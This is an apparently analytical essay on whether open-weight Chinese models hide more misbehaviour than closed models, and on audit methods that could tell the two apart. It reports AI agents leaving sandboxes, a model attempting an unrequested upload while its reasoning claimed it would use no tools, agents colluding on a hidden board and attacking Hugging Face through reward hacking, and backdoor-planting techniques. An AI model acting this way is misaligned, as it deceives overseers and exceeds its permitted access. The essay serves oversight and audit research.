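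The reports on Irregular's work give no rate for this rule-breaking and no result for a closed model under the same ban, so it is unclear whether GLM-5.3 breaks such rules more often than its closed rivals. In Irregular's cyberattack tests of closed models, GPT-6 Astra completed nine of ten scenarios and Gemini 4 Argon completed all twelve, according to Realtid's *Kinesisk AI hackade nätverk i test*. However, the tests weren't identical, and they measure ability rather than honesty.

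### What a count of studies can show

According to The Straits Times' *China's AI agents can lie and scheme*, Reuters examined more than 200 documents in September 2026 and found at least 20 studies or evaluations since 2025 in which agents running on Chinese models deceived people, copied themselves or tested boundaries. Most were controlled experiments, many designed to provoke failures. Reuters found no evidence that a Chinese agent had independently escaped to the wider internet or evaded shutdown.

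Twenty studies are enough to show that the behaviour exists in Chinese models, but not how common it is. Estimating that would also require a figure such as the number of studies that looked for the behaviour and found nothing. Two other factors would raise the count. Researchers tend to publish striking failures, and independent teams can run and modify open-weight models more easily than closed ones.

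Reuters also didn't search for American cases in the same way, so its count can't show that Chinese models are worse. Where the studies tested both, American models often behaved similarly. Alex Mallen of Redwood Research, a non-profit that studies risks from advanced AI, told Reuters that US laboratories were seeing the same warning signs, and that the Chinese systems were less capable.

Disclosure can distort the comparison in the other direction. American companies have reported several incidents with their closed models, and they face more questions from employees and the press than Chinese companies do. Scott Singer of the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace pointed out that similar incidents in China might never become public. Open weights wouldn't reveal them either, because such incidents happen inside the developer's systems, often before the model is released.

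## Incidents in which outsiders could not tell a plant from an accident

In October 2026, the Canadian AI company Cohere was testing one of Alibaba's open-weight models when the model tried, without being asked, to send a file to a storage address in Beijing. Cohere had the model's weights but not its training records, and couldn't tell whether someone had planted the behaviour or whether it was an accidental result of training. Closed American models had done more harm that summer, and outsiders had to rely mostly on the developers' accounts of what had happened.

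### The upload attempt

The model was Qwen3.8-Flash-Next, which Alibaba had released in August as a preview of its next design. Constantin (2026) describes the incident in detail in *Cohere says Alibaba's Qwen3.8 tried to upload a file to Beijing*. Cohere was testing the model on a Microsoft benchmark for AI agents that do a security analyst's job, and had asked it to write a rule for detecting malicious file downloads. The model wrote in its reasoning that it would not use any tools. It then inspected the machine, tried to upload a short test string to an Alibaba Cloud storage address, and checked whether the upload had worked. The upload failed because Cohere's sandbox, an isolated test environment, had no internet connection.

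When Cohere ran the same prompt again, the model wrote a correct detection rule. Cohere says the behaviour occurred in fewer than one in 100,000 of the model's actions across its tests. Up to 100 attempts a week could therefore occur on a service that handles 10 million agent actions a week, if its work resembles Cohere's tests.

At a rate of one in 100,000, a company that tried the model for 10,000 actions before adopting it would have less than a 10% chance of seeing the behaviour. It would need about 300,000 actions for a 95% chance. If Cohere's estimate came from a single attempt, the true rate could be more than five times higher or about forty times lower.

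Cohere's *Concerning behavior from a popular open-weight AI model* presents the attempt as a warning to companies that run open-weight models on their own servers because they believe this keeps their data inside the company. The warning holds whatever caused the attempt, because a model that can run commands on a machine with internet access can send data out, even if the company owns the machine.

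Cohere has a commercial interest in the warning. The broadcaster CNA reports that the company sells its models to businesses and governments as a "sovereign AI" provider and competes with free models such as Qwen. According to The Indian Express, the US Department of Homeland Security had ordered civilian agencies to remove DeepSeek's products a week earlier, and Cohere's post asked governments to clarify whether their restrictions on Chinese AI cover models running on government computers. Cohere's co-founder Ivan Zhang said he was not asking for full regulation of open-weight models.

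Outsiders can check some of Cohere's evidence. After developers asked for more, Cohere published the raw traces of its tests, which record what the model wrote and did, and a script for reproducing the behaviour. One researcher who analysed the traces concluded that Qwen can invent suspicious web addresses, but found no evidence that Alibaba had deliberately planted a backdoor.

To replicate the result rather than just read the traces, someone would have to run the model for hundreds of thousands of actions, without prompting it towards an upload, and see whether it attempts one again.

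Alibaba was not immediately available for comment outside business hours, according to CNA. The Vanguard USA's *Cohere says Alibaba Qwen3.8 tried a Beijing file upload* reports that neither Cohere's post nor TechCrunch's report included a response from Alibaba. On 15 November 2026, Owen's *What Cohere's Qwen egress finding means for self-hosters*, which drew on a report by the technology site InfoQ, still described any explanation of the cause as a guess.

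### The objection about prompting

Cohere also tried to find out what had set off the attempt. It gave the model the beginning of its own network command and had it complete the command hundreds of times. In 23% to 36% of the completions, the model wrote the internal address from which cloud servers fetch temporary access keys. Cohere interprets this as an attempt to obtain credentials, though its sandbox contained no working keys.

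Cohere then added an option that saves a download to disk. With this change, the model wrote a web address in 92% of completions, up from 4%. The share of hosts that were on Cohere's watchlist rose from 0.5% to 23%, and the most common was an Alibaba service for passing on files.

Critics objected that Cohere was steering the model towards the behaviour instead of measuring how often it occurs unprompted. They are right about these follow-up tests. The chance that a model contacts a suspicious address on its own is

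P(starts a network command) × P(chooses a suspicious address, given that it has started one)

Cohere supplied the start of the command, so its percentages measure only how often the model then chose a suspicious address. Suppose a model starts such a command in one action in 20,000, an invented figure. If it then chose a suspicious address 23% of the time, it would contact one about once in 87,000 actions. The result also depends heavily on the words the tester supplies, since adding one option raised the rate from 0.5% to 23%.

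Another reason the access-key address is weak evidence of a plant is that servers on Amazon's, Google's and Microsoft's clouds all use it, so a model could easily have learned it from ordinary technical documents. The Alibaba address is more distinctive, but a model trained on Alibaba's own systems would probably have seen it often.

Cohere says the original attempt happened without such prompting, so none of this explains it. IBTimes UK's *Alibaba AI Model Secretly Tried To Send Data To Beijing Server* describes a likely innocent cause. Companies train agents in thousands of simulated environments and reward them for finishing tasks. If many of these environments saved files on Alibaba's cloud, the model could have learned to save files there by default.

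### Scoring the two explanations

A planted backdoor would leave partly different evidence from behaviour left over by accident from training. In the table, a fact counts as evidence for whichever explanation makes it more likely.

| Known fact | If someone planted the behaviour | If it is training residue | Favours |
|---|---|---|---|
| The destination was an Alibaba storage address in Beijing | Useful to whoever controls the address, but easy to trace | Expected if the training environments saved files there | Residue, slightly |
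| The model tried to send a test string | A theft would normally send something valuable, though an attacker might test the connection first | Expected of a habit from practice tasks | Residue |
| The rerun was clean | A reliable trigger in the prompt should have worked again | Expected at such a low rate | Residue |
| The reasoning said the model would use no tools | Could be concealment | Could be a mismatch between reasoning and action | Neither |
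| With prompting, the model wrote other suspicious addresses | Would suit a thief, but makes discovery more likely | Expected after training on many network commands | Residue, slightly |

The clean rerun counts most against the simplest kind of backdoor, one with a fixed trigger. Lamerton and Roger's fixed-trigger model responded nearly 100% of the time, so a similar trigger in Cohere's prompt should have worked both times. But an agent also reads what it finds on the machine as it works, and repeating the prompt might not have reproduced a trigger that appeared only during the original run. An attacker could also make a backdoor work only occasionally, though this would make it less useful.

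The test string is another difference between this case and a backdoor known to have been built for theft. Help Net Security's *With open-weight AI, more of the security burden falls on enterprises* (2026) reports that the security company ProjectDiscovery hid such a backdoor in an older Qwen model, using a public dataset and a rented processor. When triggered, the model disclosed real project credentials. Cohere has reported nothing similar from Qwen3.8-Flash-Next.

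The statement about tools is harder to interpret than the headlines suggested. Writing a detection rule requires no tools, so the model may have described the task correctly before a habit from training took over. A backdoored model might also write the same sentence to mislead anyone reading its reasoning. In either case, someone who monitored only the reasoning would have missed the upload.

In late September, a month before Cohere's report, an Alibaba group published a paper that tested Qwen3.8 alongside models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Z.ai. According to Alex Colville, an analyst at the Australian research institute ASPI, the paper found that Qwen3.8 sometimes tried to leave its sandbox to look for answers, but it didn't measure whether these attempts succeeded. This finding makes an accident more plausible because Alibaba already knew that its training had produced agents that ignored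 their limits. But reward hacking alone doesn't explain what Cohere saw, because uploading a test string could not improve a model's score the way looking for an answer could.

Taken together, the facts favour training residue. How confident a reader should be also depends on how likely a plant seemed beforehand:

odds of a plant after the evidence = odds before × (chance of the evidence if planted / chance if residue)

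Suppose the evidence is five times as likely to appear with residue as with a plant. Someone who began with a 10% suspicion of a plant should end at about 2%, while someone who began at 50% should end at about 17%. These numbers are invented, but they show how two people can agree about every fact in the traces and still disagree about the risk of using the model. The ratio also depends on the kind of plant. If an attacker designed an occasional backdoor to look like residue, the ratio would be close to one, and the evidence would barely change either person's suspicion.

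The Vanguard USA reports that Cohere believes nobody outside the laboratory that trained the model can say whether the behaviour was planted or accidental. Outsiders cannot be certain, but Alibaba's training records could settle much of the question. If an employee planted the behaviour secretly, even Alibaba's managers might not know.

### Ruling out a repackager

Someone other than Alibaba could also have altered the model after its release. Help Net Security describes BadEngram, an attack developed by researchers at Pillar Security and Fujitsu Research of Europe. It plants a backdoor in the built-in memory that some newer models use to recall what they have learned. In one experiment, the changes affected about 0.02% of a model's parameters. In a separate test, the researchers confined a backdoor to the memory of Qwen3.8-Flash-Next, the model that Cohere tested.

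This shows that a repackager could have planted something, but not that one did. A hash check against Alibaba's original would settle the question for any one copy. Testers can also compare builds from different publishers. If four publishers prepared their builds independently and all four show the same behaviour, it almost certainly comes from the weights that Alibaba released, because a single repackager could not have altered all four.

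Such a result would still not show intent, because a backdoor planted at Alibaba and an accidental behaviour from Alibaba's training would both pass into every faithful copy. The test narrows down where the behaviour entered the model, which helps a company decide whether downloading a cleaner copy would solve its problem.

In a joint paper on open-weight models, Microsoft and NVIDIA recommend that companies use cryptographic signatures to establish where a model file came from before testing how it behaves. They argue that "no volume of behavioral testing establishes what an artifact is, only how it behaves".

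### Closed models that broke out of their tests

Closed American models were involved in several more serious incidents in 2026. The largest began on 11 July, when a group of AI agents attacked Hugging Face, the model-sharing site. Hugging Face disclosed the attack on 16 July. According to the *OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* (August 2026), OpenAI did not find until 20 July, a week after the attack ended, that its own agents had probably carried it out. It took that long even though OpenAI ran the agents and had full white-box access to its models.

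Colville reports that OpenAI identified reward hacking as a main cause. In August, METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, published an independent investigation of the agents' behaviour and reasoning. METR found that about 1,200 supposedly isolated agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on an unauthorised message board, and that about 700 of them had joined the attack. It concluded that they seemed to be mainly trying to understand how the evaluation scored them.

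The accident explanation is better supported here than in the Qwen case, because METR could study the agents' reasoning across many runs, whereas Cohere had one strange action and a sentence of reasoning that contradicted it. But METR's evidence came from a developer that chose to cooperate, and the public can't download the models and repeat the evaluation.

Anthropic disclosed its own incidents on 30 July. Anadolu Agency's *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests* (July 2026) reports that Claude Opus 4.7, Claude Mythos 5 and an internal model broke into three real organisations during misconfigured evaluations, some dating back to April. A malicious software package that Mythos 5 published ran on 15 systems. The affected organisations could examine their own machines, but only Anthropic had the full record of the models' instructions and the reasons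 for their actions.

OpenAI and Anthropic have an interest in describing such incidents as accidents, and Cohere has an interest in publicising a rival's odd behaviour. Their accounts may still be accurate. Outsiders can check whether Cohere exaggerated by downloading Qwen3.8-Flash-Next and studying its traces, but they have few ways to check whether OpenAI or Anthropic played down an incident.

Outsiders know even less about GPT-6.1 Astra. OpenAI had planned to release it in October but shelved it because it did not reliably stay within its authorised scope in internal tests, as Reuters reported in *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* (September 2026). Withholding the model protects customers and makes the behaviour rarer among released closed models, but it leaves outsiders with nothing to test. They can't tell whether the model misunderstood its limits,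 learned to ignore them in training, or had some planted tendency.

### Who found what, and who could check

According to Colville, the American start-up Frontier Security tested Moonshot's open-weight Kimi K3 in August in a misconfigured sandbox that let the model reach selected websites, including the code-sharing site GitHub. Kimi K3 went straight to GitHub. The test shows that the model will use network access when it has it, but not that it can break out of a secure environment.

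The table compares how each case came to light.

| Case | Who brought it to light | Who held the main logs | What outsiders could check |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.8-Flash-Next | Cohere, a competitor | Cohere, which then published its traces | The traces, the script and the weights |
| OpenAI's agents at Hugging Face | Hugging Face, the victim | OpenAI and Hugging Face | Published investigations |
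| Anthropic's three breaches | Anthropic | Anthropic, with partial records at the victims | Mostly Anthropic's account |
| GPT-6.1 Astra | Press reports about internal tests | OpenAI | Almost nothing |
| Kimi K3 | Frontier Security, an outside tester | Frontier Security | The weights, in a similar test environment |

In the two open-weight cases, people outside the developer found the behaviour, and others could test the same model. In the closed-model cases, outsiders depended on the developer, a victim or a journalist for information. This difference in visibility is not evidence of which type of model misbehaves more often, especially since the two open-weight incidents were much less serious than the attack on Hugging Face.

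Earlier signs of the same behaviour may have appeared in Alibaba's or Moonshot's training logs, but outsiders have to rely on what the developers publish about those logs.

### What Chinese laboratories disclose

Colville asks whether the public would hear about it if a Chinese laboratory had an incident like the one at Hugging Face. China's 2025 rules require companies to report serious cybersecurity incidents to the authorities, but not to the public. The United States has no comprehensive federal requirement for public disclosure either. OpenAI and Anthropic published their accounts despite this weak oversight, though OpenAI did so only after the victim had made the attack public.

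A Chinese victim might be a less reliable source because it too could report the incident only to the authorities. Colville also points out that many Chinese laboratories withhold details of their internal safety tests and have no whistleblower policies.

Developers' technical papers contain some useful admissions. DeepSeek disclosed the most, reporting that its model found another way to reach GitHub after being denied access, tried to forge official system instructions, and brought down internal systems. Xiaomi and Z.ai also reported agents using available network access to look for answers outside their tests. Moonshot wrote that early versions of Kimi K3 sometimes crashed its systems during training, but did not mention the model's tendency to leave a sandbox, which Frontier Security observed. MiniMax described reward hacking in mathematical proofs and chatbot training without saying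 whether its agents had tried to escape.

None of these papers describes an agent breaking out of a properly secured sandbox or causing an incident in another organisation's systems, and Colville knows of no outside evaluator who has found evidence of either. There are at least three possible reasons: Chinese models may not have done either, their developers may not have noticed, or the developers may have decided not to publish it. The papers don't contain enough information to tell which is correct.

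Government policy can also change what a company publishes. Z.ai kept a public list of software vulnerabilities that GLM-5.3 had found, and said that all of them were already public. The list later disappeared from its website, where Z.ai now says that future findings will appear through state databases. The list covered flaws in other people's software rather than the model's own misbehaviour, but its disappearance shows that the public can lose access to information a laboratory was willing to disclose.

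### Why incident counts can mislead

A count of public incidents depends on several things besides how the models behave:

public incidents = agent actions × incidents per action × share noticed × share made public

Suppose two laboratories each run 100 million agent actions and have ten serious incidents. The first notices eight and publishes all of them, while the second notices five and publishes one. In the public record, the first laboratory's models would look eight times as dangerous as the second's, although both have the same incident rate. The same problem affects any real comparison in which the shares of incidents noticed and published are unknown.

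Better monitoring can make a laboratory look worse. If a laboratory that had been reporting one in ten of its incidents began to notice and publish all of them, its count would rise tenfold without any change in its models. A company that worries about its reputation therefore has a reason to avoid close monitoring, unless regulators or customers reward it for reporting. A laboratory that runs many more agents will also have more incidents at the same rate per action.

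Open weights allow people whom the developer doesn't control to observe a model's behaviour. Cohere could publish its finding about Qwen3.8-Flash-Next without Alibaba's permission, and the behaviour might otherwise have gone unreported. If Alibaba had offered the model only as a service that ran commands on its own machines, the test string would probably have travelled between Alibaba computers, leaving outsiders no trace to publish.

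## Studies and records that would separate the two explanations

A planned study can change one thing at a time, so unlike a count of incidents, it can separate how often models misbehave from how closely people watch them. If auditors get the same access to open-weight and closed models, any difference in what they find should come from the models. Auditors could also examine one model twice, with more access the second time, in which case any extra findings should come from the added access.

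### Open and closed models from one developer

OpenAI and Alibaba each make both closed and open-weight models, so comparing two models from the same company removes differences between countries and most differences between firms. Auditors would first send the same prompts to both models, with no added filters or system prompt, and without using the open model's weights. If they found more hidden behaviour in the open-weight model at this stage, that would favour a difference in kind. If the models looked alike at this stage, but the auditors found more in the open one once they used its weights, that would favour a difference in visibility.

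The closed model in a pair will often be larger or newer, which could also explain a difference between the two. There are also few pairs to test. If 2% of models have a particular behaviour, a sample of 20 open-weight models would include, on average, fewer than one that has it. This design is therefore suited to studying common faults, such as a political slant, but provides almost no evidence about rare backdoors.

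Some developers offer a model as a service first and publish its weights later, which allows a cleaner test of visibility. The model stays the same, so p can't change. If auditors find something after the release that they missed before it, access to the weights made the difference. The auditors would have to check that the published file is the model the service ran, and the test wouldn't show whether closed models in general contain less hidden behaviour.

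DeepSeek may soon provide more pairs. Kommersant's *DeepSeek ограничит выпуск ИИ-моделей с открытым кодом* reports that the company will rate its models for cyberattacks, chemical and biological threats, manipulation and loss of human control, and will keep the weights private if it judges the risk too high. But a comparison between its open and closed models would then be biased, because DeepSeek would have sorted them by risk. Old test results can't replace that comparison, because too few were published. According to the Bulgarian article *И в Китай се разтревожиха за безопасността*, the research firm SemiAnalysis found published safety tests for only 3.6% of 857 models from nine leading Chinese companies.

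### Closed weights under the tools used on open ones

The most direct study would let outsiders run the same scanners, probes and training tests on closed weights that they already run on open ones. If they found hidden behaviour about as often in both, outsiders' limited access would explain the low number of public findings about closed models. If equally strong tools found clearly less in closed models, that would favour the explanation that the models themselves differ. Neither result would cover backdoors that the tools miss, such as those triggered by the meaning of an input. A dishonest developer could also give the testers a clean copy of the model.

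Developers don't want to give away their weights, and evaluators don't want to reveal their test questions. *Frontier AI Oversight and Governance* (MINT Research, 2026) describes an August 2026 pilot that avoided both. AVERI, a non-profit that works on AI auditing, evaluated Google's closed model Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite. Google ran the model in a secure enclave, a sealed part of a computer whose contents even the machine's owner can't read. Both sides approved the code in advance, and the hardware certified that the enclave was running only that code. The weights and prompts then entered the enclave encrypted, and only AVERI could decrypt the answers.

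The pilot still required some trust in Google. AVERI couldn't inspect all of Google's code, and Google's own services signed and verified the hardware's certificate. The test fitted on a single graphics processor, so it is unclear how well the method would work for a frontier model. AVERI gave its results to Google privately and did not publish a score.

AVERI looked only at the model's answers. In principle, a backdoor scanner could run inside the same enclave, with only its result released. This would give outsiders the kind of evidence they can now get only from open weights.

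Rival developers could also examine each other's models. In August 2025, OpenAI and Anthropic published results from their safety tests of each other's closed models, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic teams up with OpenAI for security tests and warns that AI*. Anthropic concluded that OpenAI's o3 was better aligned than its own models. A company gains little by praising a competitor, so this finding is more believable than a developer's praise of its own models. But both companies described the tests as artificial, and behavioural tests can't replace a scan of the weights.

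### Planted controls that the auditor can't recognise

Published values of d, the detection rate, come from model organisms that researchers built and audited separately. It would be better to measure d during the audit itself. A separate team would plant known behaviours in copies of some real models and mix them with unaltered ones, which should be included because false alarms were so common in the UK AI Security Institute's game. The auditors would examine all of them without knowing which had been altered.

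Suppose the auditors find k of the m planted behaviours, and find hidden behaviour in r of N real models. Ignoring false alarms, the estimates are

d = k / m and p = r / (N × d)

These are invented results from an audit of 100 real models of each type, with 40 controls of each type:

| | Controls found | Estimated d | Real findings | Estimated p |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Open-weight | 34 of 40 | 85% | 17 of 100 | 20% |
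| Closed | 12 of 40 | 30% | 6 of 100 | 20% |

The auditors found almost three times as much hidden behaviour in the open-weight models as in the closed ones, but the estimates of p are the same for both groups, so the results favour a difference in visibility. If the auditors had also found 12 of the 40 controls among the open-weight models, the estimate of p for that group would be 57%, and the results would favour a difference in kind.

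With only 40 controls, the 95% confidence interval for the closed models' d runs from about 16% to 44%, so p could be from 14% to 38% even before allowing for chance in the six real findings. With 400 controls, the range for p would narrow to about 17% to 24%. Building that many altered copies of a frontier model would be expensive, though several small add-ons to one model might cost much less.

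For closed models, someone also needs permission to plant the controls. Banerjee and Aarne recommend that the US government organise exercises in which private security companies try to poison frontier models. They propose this to improve defences, but the poisoned models could also serve as controls. The estimate would still be wrong if real attackers hid their work better than the companies did.

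### Suspected triggers with matched neutral prompts

Neither CrowdStrike nor Booz Allen published full results for neutral controls. A better test would pair each suspected trigger with a neutral phrase of the same length and form. For example, one prompt would describe a bank based in Tibet and its partner a bank based in Tuscany. The effect of the trigger is

rate of insecure code with the trigger − rate with the neutral phrase

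The tester would register the phrases, tasks, number of answers and method of analysis before starting. This prevents anyone from searching through hundreds of comparisons afterwards and reporting the largest difference, and it forces the tester to plan for enough answers. A study needs about 410 independent answers for each phrase to have an 80% chance of detecting a rise like the one CrowdStrike reported, from 19% to 27.2%. CrowdStrike had at most 250. A study that tests 20 triggers and tightens the significance threshold to allow for that needs about 780.

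The test needs only black-box access, so researchers can run it the same way on open-weight and closed models. If a developer's open model reacted to a trigger and its closed model didn't, that would support the view that the two kinds of model differ in that behaviour. If both reacted, and people had previously reported the fault only in the open one, the fault would just have been more visible there. The test can't find a trigger that nobody thought to list, and a positive result wouldn't show whether anyone intended the behaviour.

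A developer could read a public register and train the model to pass. To avoid this, the tester can publish a hash of the list first and reveal the list after the test, which proves that the phrases didn't change. If the model is hosted, the host can still see every prompt in plain text during the test. Running the test in an enclave like AVERI's would prevent this.

### Inspecting the training run

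Apollo Research, which evaluates AI models for deception, argued in July 2026 that outsiders should examine the training process as well as the finished model. According to MINT Research, Apollo suggests three levels of access: an assessor could test snapshots saved during training, read the training data and inspect the practice environments, or review how the developer responded to warning signs.

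Apollo expects some bad tendencies to grow partway through training and then become invisible before release. A developer might notice alarming reasoning and respond by training the model on nicer-looking reasoning. Each correction could be sensible, but after enough of them the model may have learned to hide the alarming reasoning instead of abandoning it. Apollo tested snapshots of OpenAI's o3 taken during training that included no safety training. In one scenario, an earlier snapshot sided with the grader against the developer's wishes 40% of the time, and a late snapshot did so 87% of the time.

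Assessors could count specific faults in the pipelines of open and closed developers, such as environments that reward leaving the sandbox, or poisoned web pages that got past the filters. Similar counts would suggest that the same mechanisms operate in both, so a gap in public findings would more likely come from how much outsiders can see. If closed developers filtered out many more of these faults, that would favour a difference in kind between open and closed models. Inspecting the data would miss a backdoor that an insider added by editing the weights.

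Developers already do some of this work privately. Anthropic checked practice environments before training Claude Mythos Preview, but said that it had not measured how well the checks worked and that some bad environments got through. After the attack on Hugging Face, OpenAI found that complex cheating had increased during a training run that contributed to the model responsible, and that later training had reinforced the cheating.

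No outsider has confirmed OpenAI's account of the training. METR's investigators spent six days at OpenAI, but the agreed scope excluded how the behaviour arose. Their report is good evidence about what the agents did, but much weaker evidence about whether training alone caused it.

### What a verifiable training record could prove

An inspector also needs to know that the data they are shown are the data the developer used. The developer could hash each batch of data, the code, the random numbers and every saved snapshot during training, and give the hashes to someone independent. The hashes reveal nothing about the data, but if the developer later changed the record, it would no longer match them.

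An auditor could then repeat parts of the training. Starting from one snapshot and using the recorded data, the auditor should arrive at roughly the next snapshot. The same calculation can give slightly different results on different machines, so the auditor would have to allow for small differences, and a very small edit might go undetected.

Repeating a few random stretches of the training run would catch widespread tampering but could easily miss a brief intervention. If an insider tampered with 10 of 10,000 stretches, an auditor who repeated 100 of them would have about a 10% chance of choosing a bad one. For a 95% chance, the auditor would have to repeat about a quarter of the run, which would be very expensive for a frontier model. Checking the stretches just before release, or those that changed the model unexpectedly, would probably be a better use of the money.

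A complete record of this kind would prove that the listed data and code produced the weights, with no secret step in between, so it would expose an employee who edited the finished file or added unlogged examples. It wouldn't prove that the listed data were harmless. Draganov and colleagues' ordinary-looking answers and the doctored random numbers in Goldwasser and colleagues' construction would both appear in the record and pass every check.

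Records could still help settle questions of intent. In the Qwen case, they could show whether Alibaba's practice environments routinely saved files to the Beijing storage address. If so, training residue would be a convincing explanation. A deliberate plant would look much more likely if the address appeared in only a handful of examples, which one employee had added late in training.

The record would help users of both open and closed models. Someone who downloads open weights can hash the file and compare the hash with the last entry in the record. A customer of a closed model also needs proof that the service is running the recorded file, which certified hardware might provide.

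Developers are far from producing such records. Banerjee and Aarne call for tamper-proof logs and auditable records of where training data came from, but judge that all their proposed defences remain badly underdeveloped and that the market won't pay for them. Developers often don't publish even a plain description of where their data came from. Stanford CRFM's *OpenAI Transparency Report* gave OpenAI a score of zero on disclosure of how it acquired the data for o3 and o4-mini. The fully open models would be a sensible place to start, since anyone with enough computing power can already repeat their training.

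### What outsiders can examine now

Brundage and colleagues describe four levels of assurance for audits of frontier developers. The lowest, AAL-1, matches the best of current practice. AAL-2, which they propose as a near-term goal for the most advanced developers, requires more private information, less reliance on the company's word and a review of the whole organisation. They consider AAL-3 and AAL-4 infeasible for now. Only AAL-4 would let auditors rule out serious deception by the company itself, so existing audits can't exclude a secret loyalty that senior executives planted and concealed.

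Access has improved since that paper came out in January 2026. On 15 October, Anthropic announced that six METR researchers had company computers, office space and access to internal systems roughly equal to that of its own risk teams, according to CNA's *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push*. The researchers still can't see customer data, legally privileged information or the models' architecture. Anthropic can require narrow redactions in METR's reports but can't veto them, and METR can say publicly whether it thinks the redactions were justified. According to Infobae's *Anthropic concede a una ONG acceso de empleado para auditar sus propios* (2026), Anthropic considers access to information about how models were trained necessary for evaluating them.

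OpenAI signed agreements with four organisations on 16 November. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* reports that, according to OpenAI, the organisations can see some of the same resources as its researchers, including snapshots, source code and training data.

| Evaluator | Developer | Subject of the work |
|---|---|---|
| METR | Anthropic | Risks, incidents and safety practices |
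| SecureBio | Anthropic | The chapter on chemical and biological weapons in a risk report |
| Apollo Research | OpenAI | Whether training encourages models to subvert oversight, and whether anyone would notice |
| METR | OpenAI | Misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest run of reinforcement learning, which trains a model through rewards |
| Transluce | OpenAI | The quality and coverage of OpenAI's alignment tests |
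| Goodfire | OpenAI | The internal workings of models during training |

Goodfire's work is closest to the white-box study of closed weights needed for the comparison, but its findings are mainly for OpenAI's researchers. It also has financial ties to the companies it might examine. ITHome's *OpenAI 与 Goodfire 达成 AI 安全合作，此前曾探讨超 50 亿美元收购* cites a report that OpenAI had discussed buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion, and that Anthropic invested $1 million in it in 2025. The projects mostly look for misbehaviour that training produces, so a search for planted triggers would need a separate agreement.

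Critics consider OpenAI's version much weaker than what its chief executive, Sam Altman, promised. The blogger thezvi, in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, points out that the projects are short, that the evaluators can talk only to certain staff, and that none of them will check whether OpenAI follows its own safety commitments. Apollo can't publish what employees tell it unless OpenAI confirms it or Apollo establishes it independently. Transluce can't publish results about models OpenAI uses only internally. Three safety researchers whom OpenAI had recently fired said these terms make it easy for the company to hide things.

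Anthropic and OpenAI also choose their evaluators. The Indian Express' *Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews, a fight over what gets* reports that both had sought significant control over what evaluators publish. Anthropic disputed that this described all of its talks, and OpenAI said it wanted only to redact confidential information. Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue* reports that Anthropic's first embedded evaluator was a business owned by the consultancy Accenture, which already had a commercial partnership with Anthropic. In an open letter, a group of evaluators argued against such ties.

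Some developers will soon be legally required to give outsiders access. An Illinois law, SB 315, will require frontier developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue to commission independent audits and publish summaries from January 2028, MINT Research reports. Signatories to the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI have already committed to giving qualified evaluators enough access, information and time. The EU's AI Act also lets the European Commission request documents from developers and evaluate their models, which could give it access to training records that people who download a model never see. But the Illinois audits will check compliance with the law, which doesn't require anyone to scan a model's weights for a trigger.

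### The order against DeepSeek

Governments have to decide what to buy before any of these studies exist. On 19 October 2026, the US Department of Homeland Security (DHS) made public an order that removes DeepSeek's products from federal civilian agencies' computer systems and bans new purchases. MeriTalk reports that Secretary Markwayne Mullin signed the order on 24 July, but CyberScoop's *DHS to ban DeepSeek from federal civilian agencies* dates his letter to 26 June. The order uses a 2018 supply-chain security law.

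It also covers other companies' products if they were "developed using DeepSeek implementations". Contractors must check whether they supplied or used such products in their government work and report any they find within three business days, according to The Legal 500's *DeepSeek Ban Creates New Compliance And Reporting Obligations For Contractors* (2026). Private companies and individuals can still use DeepSeek in other work. Crowell & Moring's *FASCSA Orders Require Exclusion And Removal Of DeepSeek AI* (2026) reports that the Department of War and the Director of National Intelligence issued parallel orders for their own systems without giving reasons.

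DHS did give reasons, but most of them concern DeepSeek's app and online service:

| Reason given by DHS | Does it apply to weights on an agency's own machine? |
|---|---|
| DeepSeek stores user data in China, where the state can demand access | No |
| Creating an account gives DeepSeek personal details and may allow tracking | No |
| Prompts may carry sensitive information to China | Only if the model or surrounding software sends data out |
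| Researchers found critical flaws in the iPhone app | No |
| The models may contain malware or other vulnerabilities | Yes |
| The models may produce inaccurate, biased or harmful content | Yes |

ITPro's *US bans DeepSeek from federal civilian agencies* quotes the notice as limiting its point about accounts to "DeepSeek-hosted instances". The malware claim most directly concerns the weights, but IBTimes UK's *US Orders DeepSeek Off Government Systems* (2026) reports that DHS supported it by citing research on the iPhone app, and a flaw in an app is not evidence of a backdoor in the weights. The warning about biased output has better support in principle, since CrowdStrike and NewsGuard had both published tests. CyberScoop notes that some of the department's privacy concerns could also apply to American models.

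The order therefore covers cases to which most of its reasons don't apply. An American company that runs DeepSeek's weights on its own servers, without sending anything to China, could still have to remove its product from an agency's systems. DHS may have had evidence it didn't publish, and a buyer is entitled to avoid a risk it can't measure. A ban is also much simpler to enforce than a rule that requires each agency to prove its copy is isolated and safe. But the order shouldn't count as a finding that DeepSeek's weights contain hidden behaviour.

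American agencies started restricting DeepSeek before most of the evidence about its weights existed. The Pentagon's information systems agency began blocking it on 28 January 2025, NDTV Profit reports, the month R1 came out. Supply-chain powers can also be used against closed American developers. In March 2026, the Department of War notified Anthropic that it was using such powers against the company, according to Mayer Brown (2026).

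The order could be hard to comply with without better provenance records. Gabrielle Hempel of the security company Exabeam told ITPro that the order's breadth raises "significant questions about software provenance". For example, a contractor's model might be based on a DeepSeek model that people fine-tuned several times without keeping records.

### The case for weights that anyone can inspect

Supporters of open weights draw almost the opposite policy conclusion from the same uncertainty. The blog flyingpenguin, for example, rejected Semgrep's claim that weights cannot be effectively inspected. On this view, a government that distrusts a developer should prefer a file it can test, freeze and isolate over a service it can only query.

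The argument is strongest on data flows. An agency that runs downloaded weights on a machine with no internet connection removes the main risks in the DeepSeek order. In *DeepSeek's hidden security risks foreshadow AI's future* (Albergotti, 2025), the security executive Alex Stamos called the risks from the weights themselves more theoretical, but expected them to grow once models could control computer systems. Agents now do that routinely. Isolating the machine prevents the kind of upload that Cohere saw, but many useful agents need an internet connection.

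The argument is weaker on backdoors. Anyone may inspect open weights, but inspection protects a buyer only if a competent person does it with a tool that can find the particular backdoor. Scanners are promising for fixed triggers but largely unproven for secret loyalties. Most users will not scan for either, and they benefit from other people's inspections only if they use the same file and learn the results.

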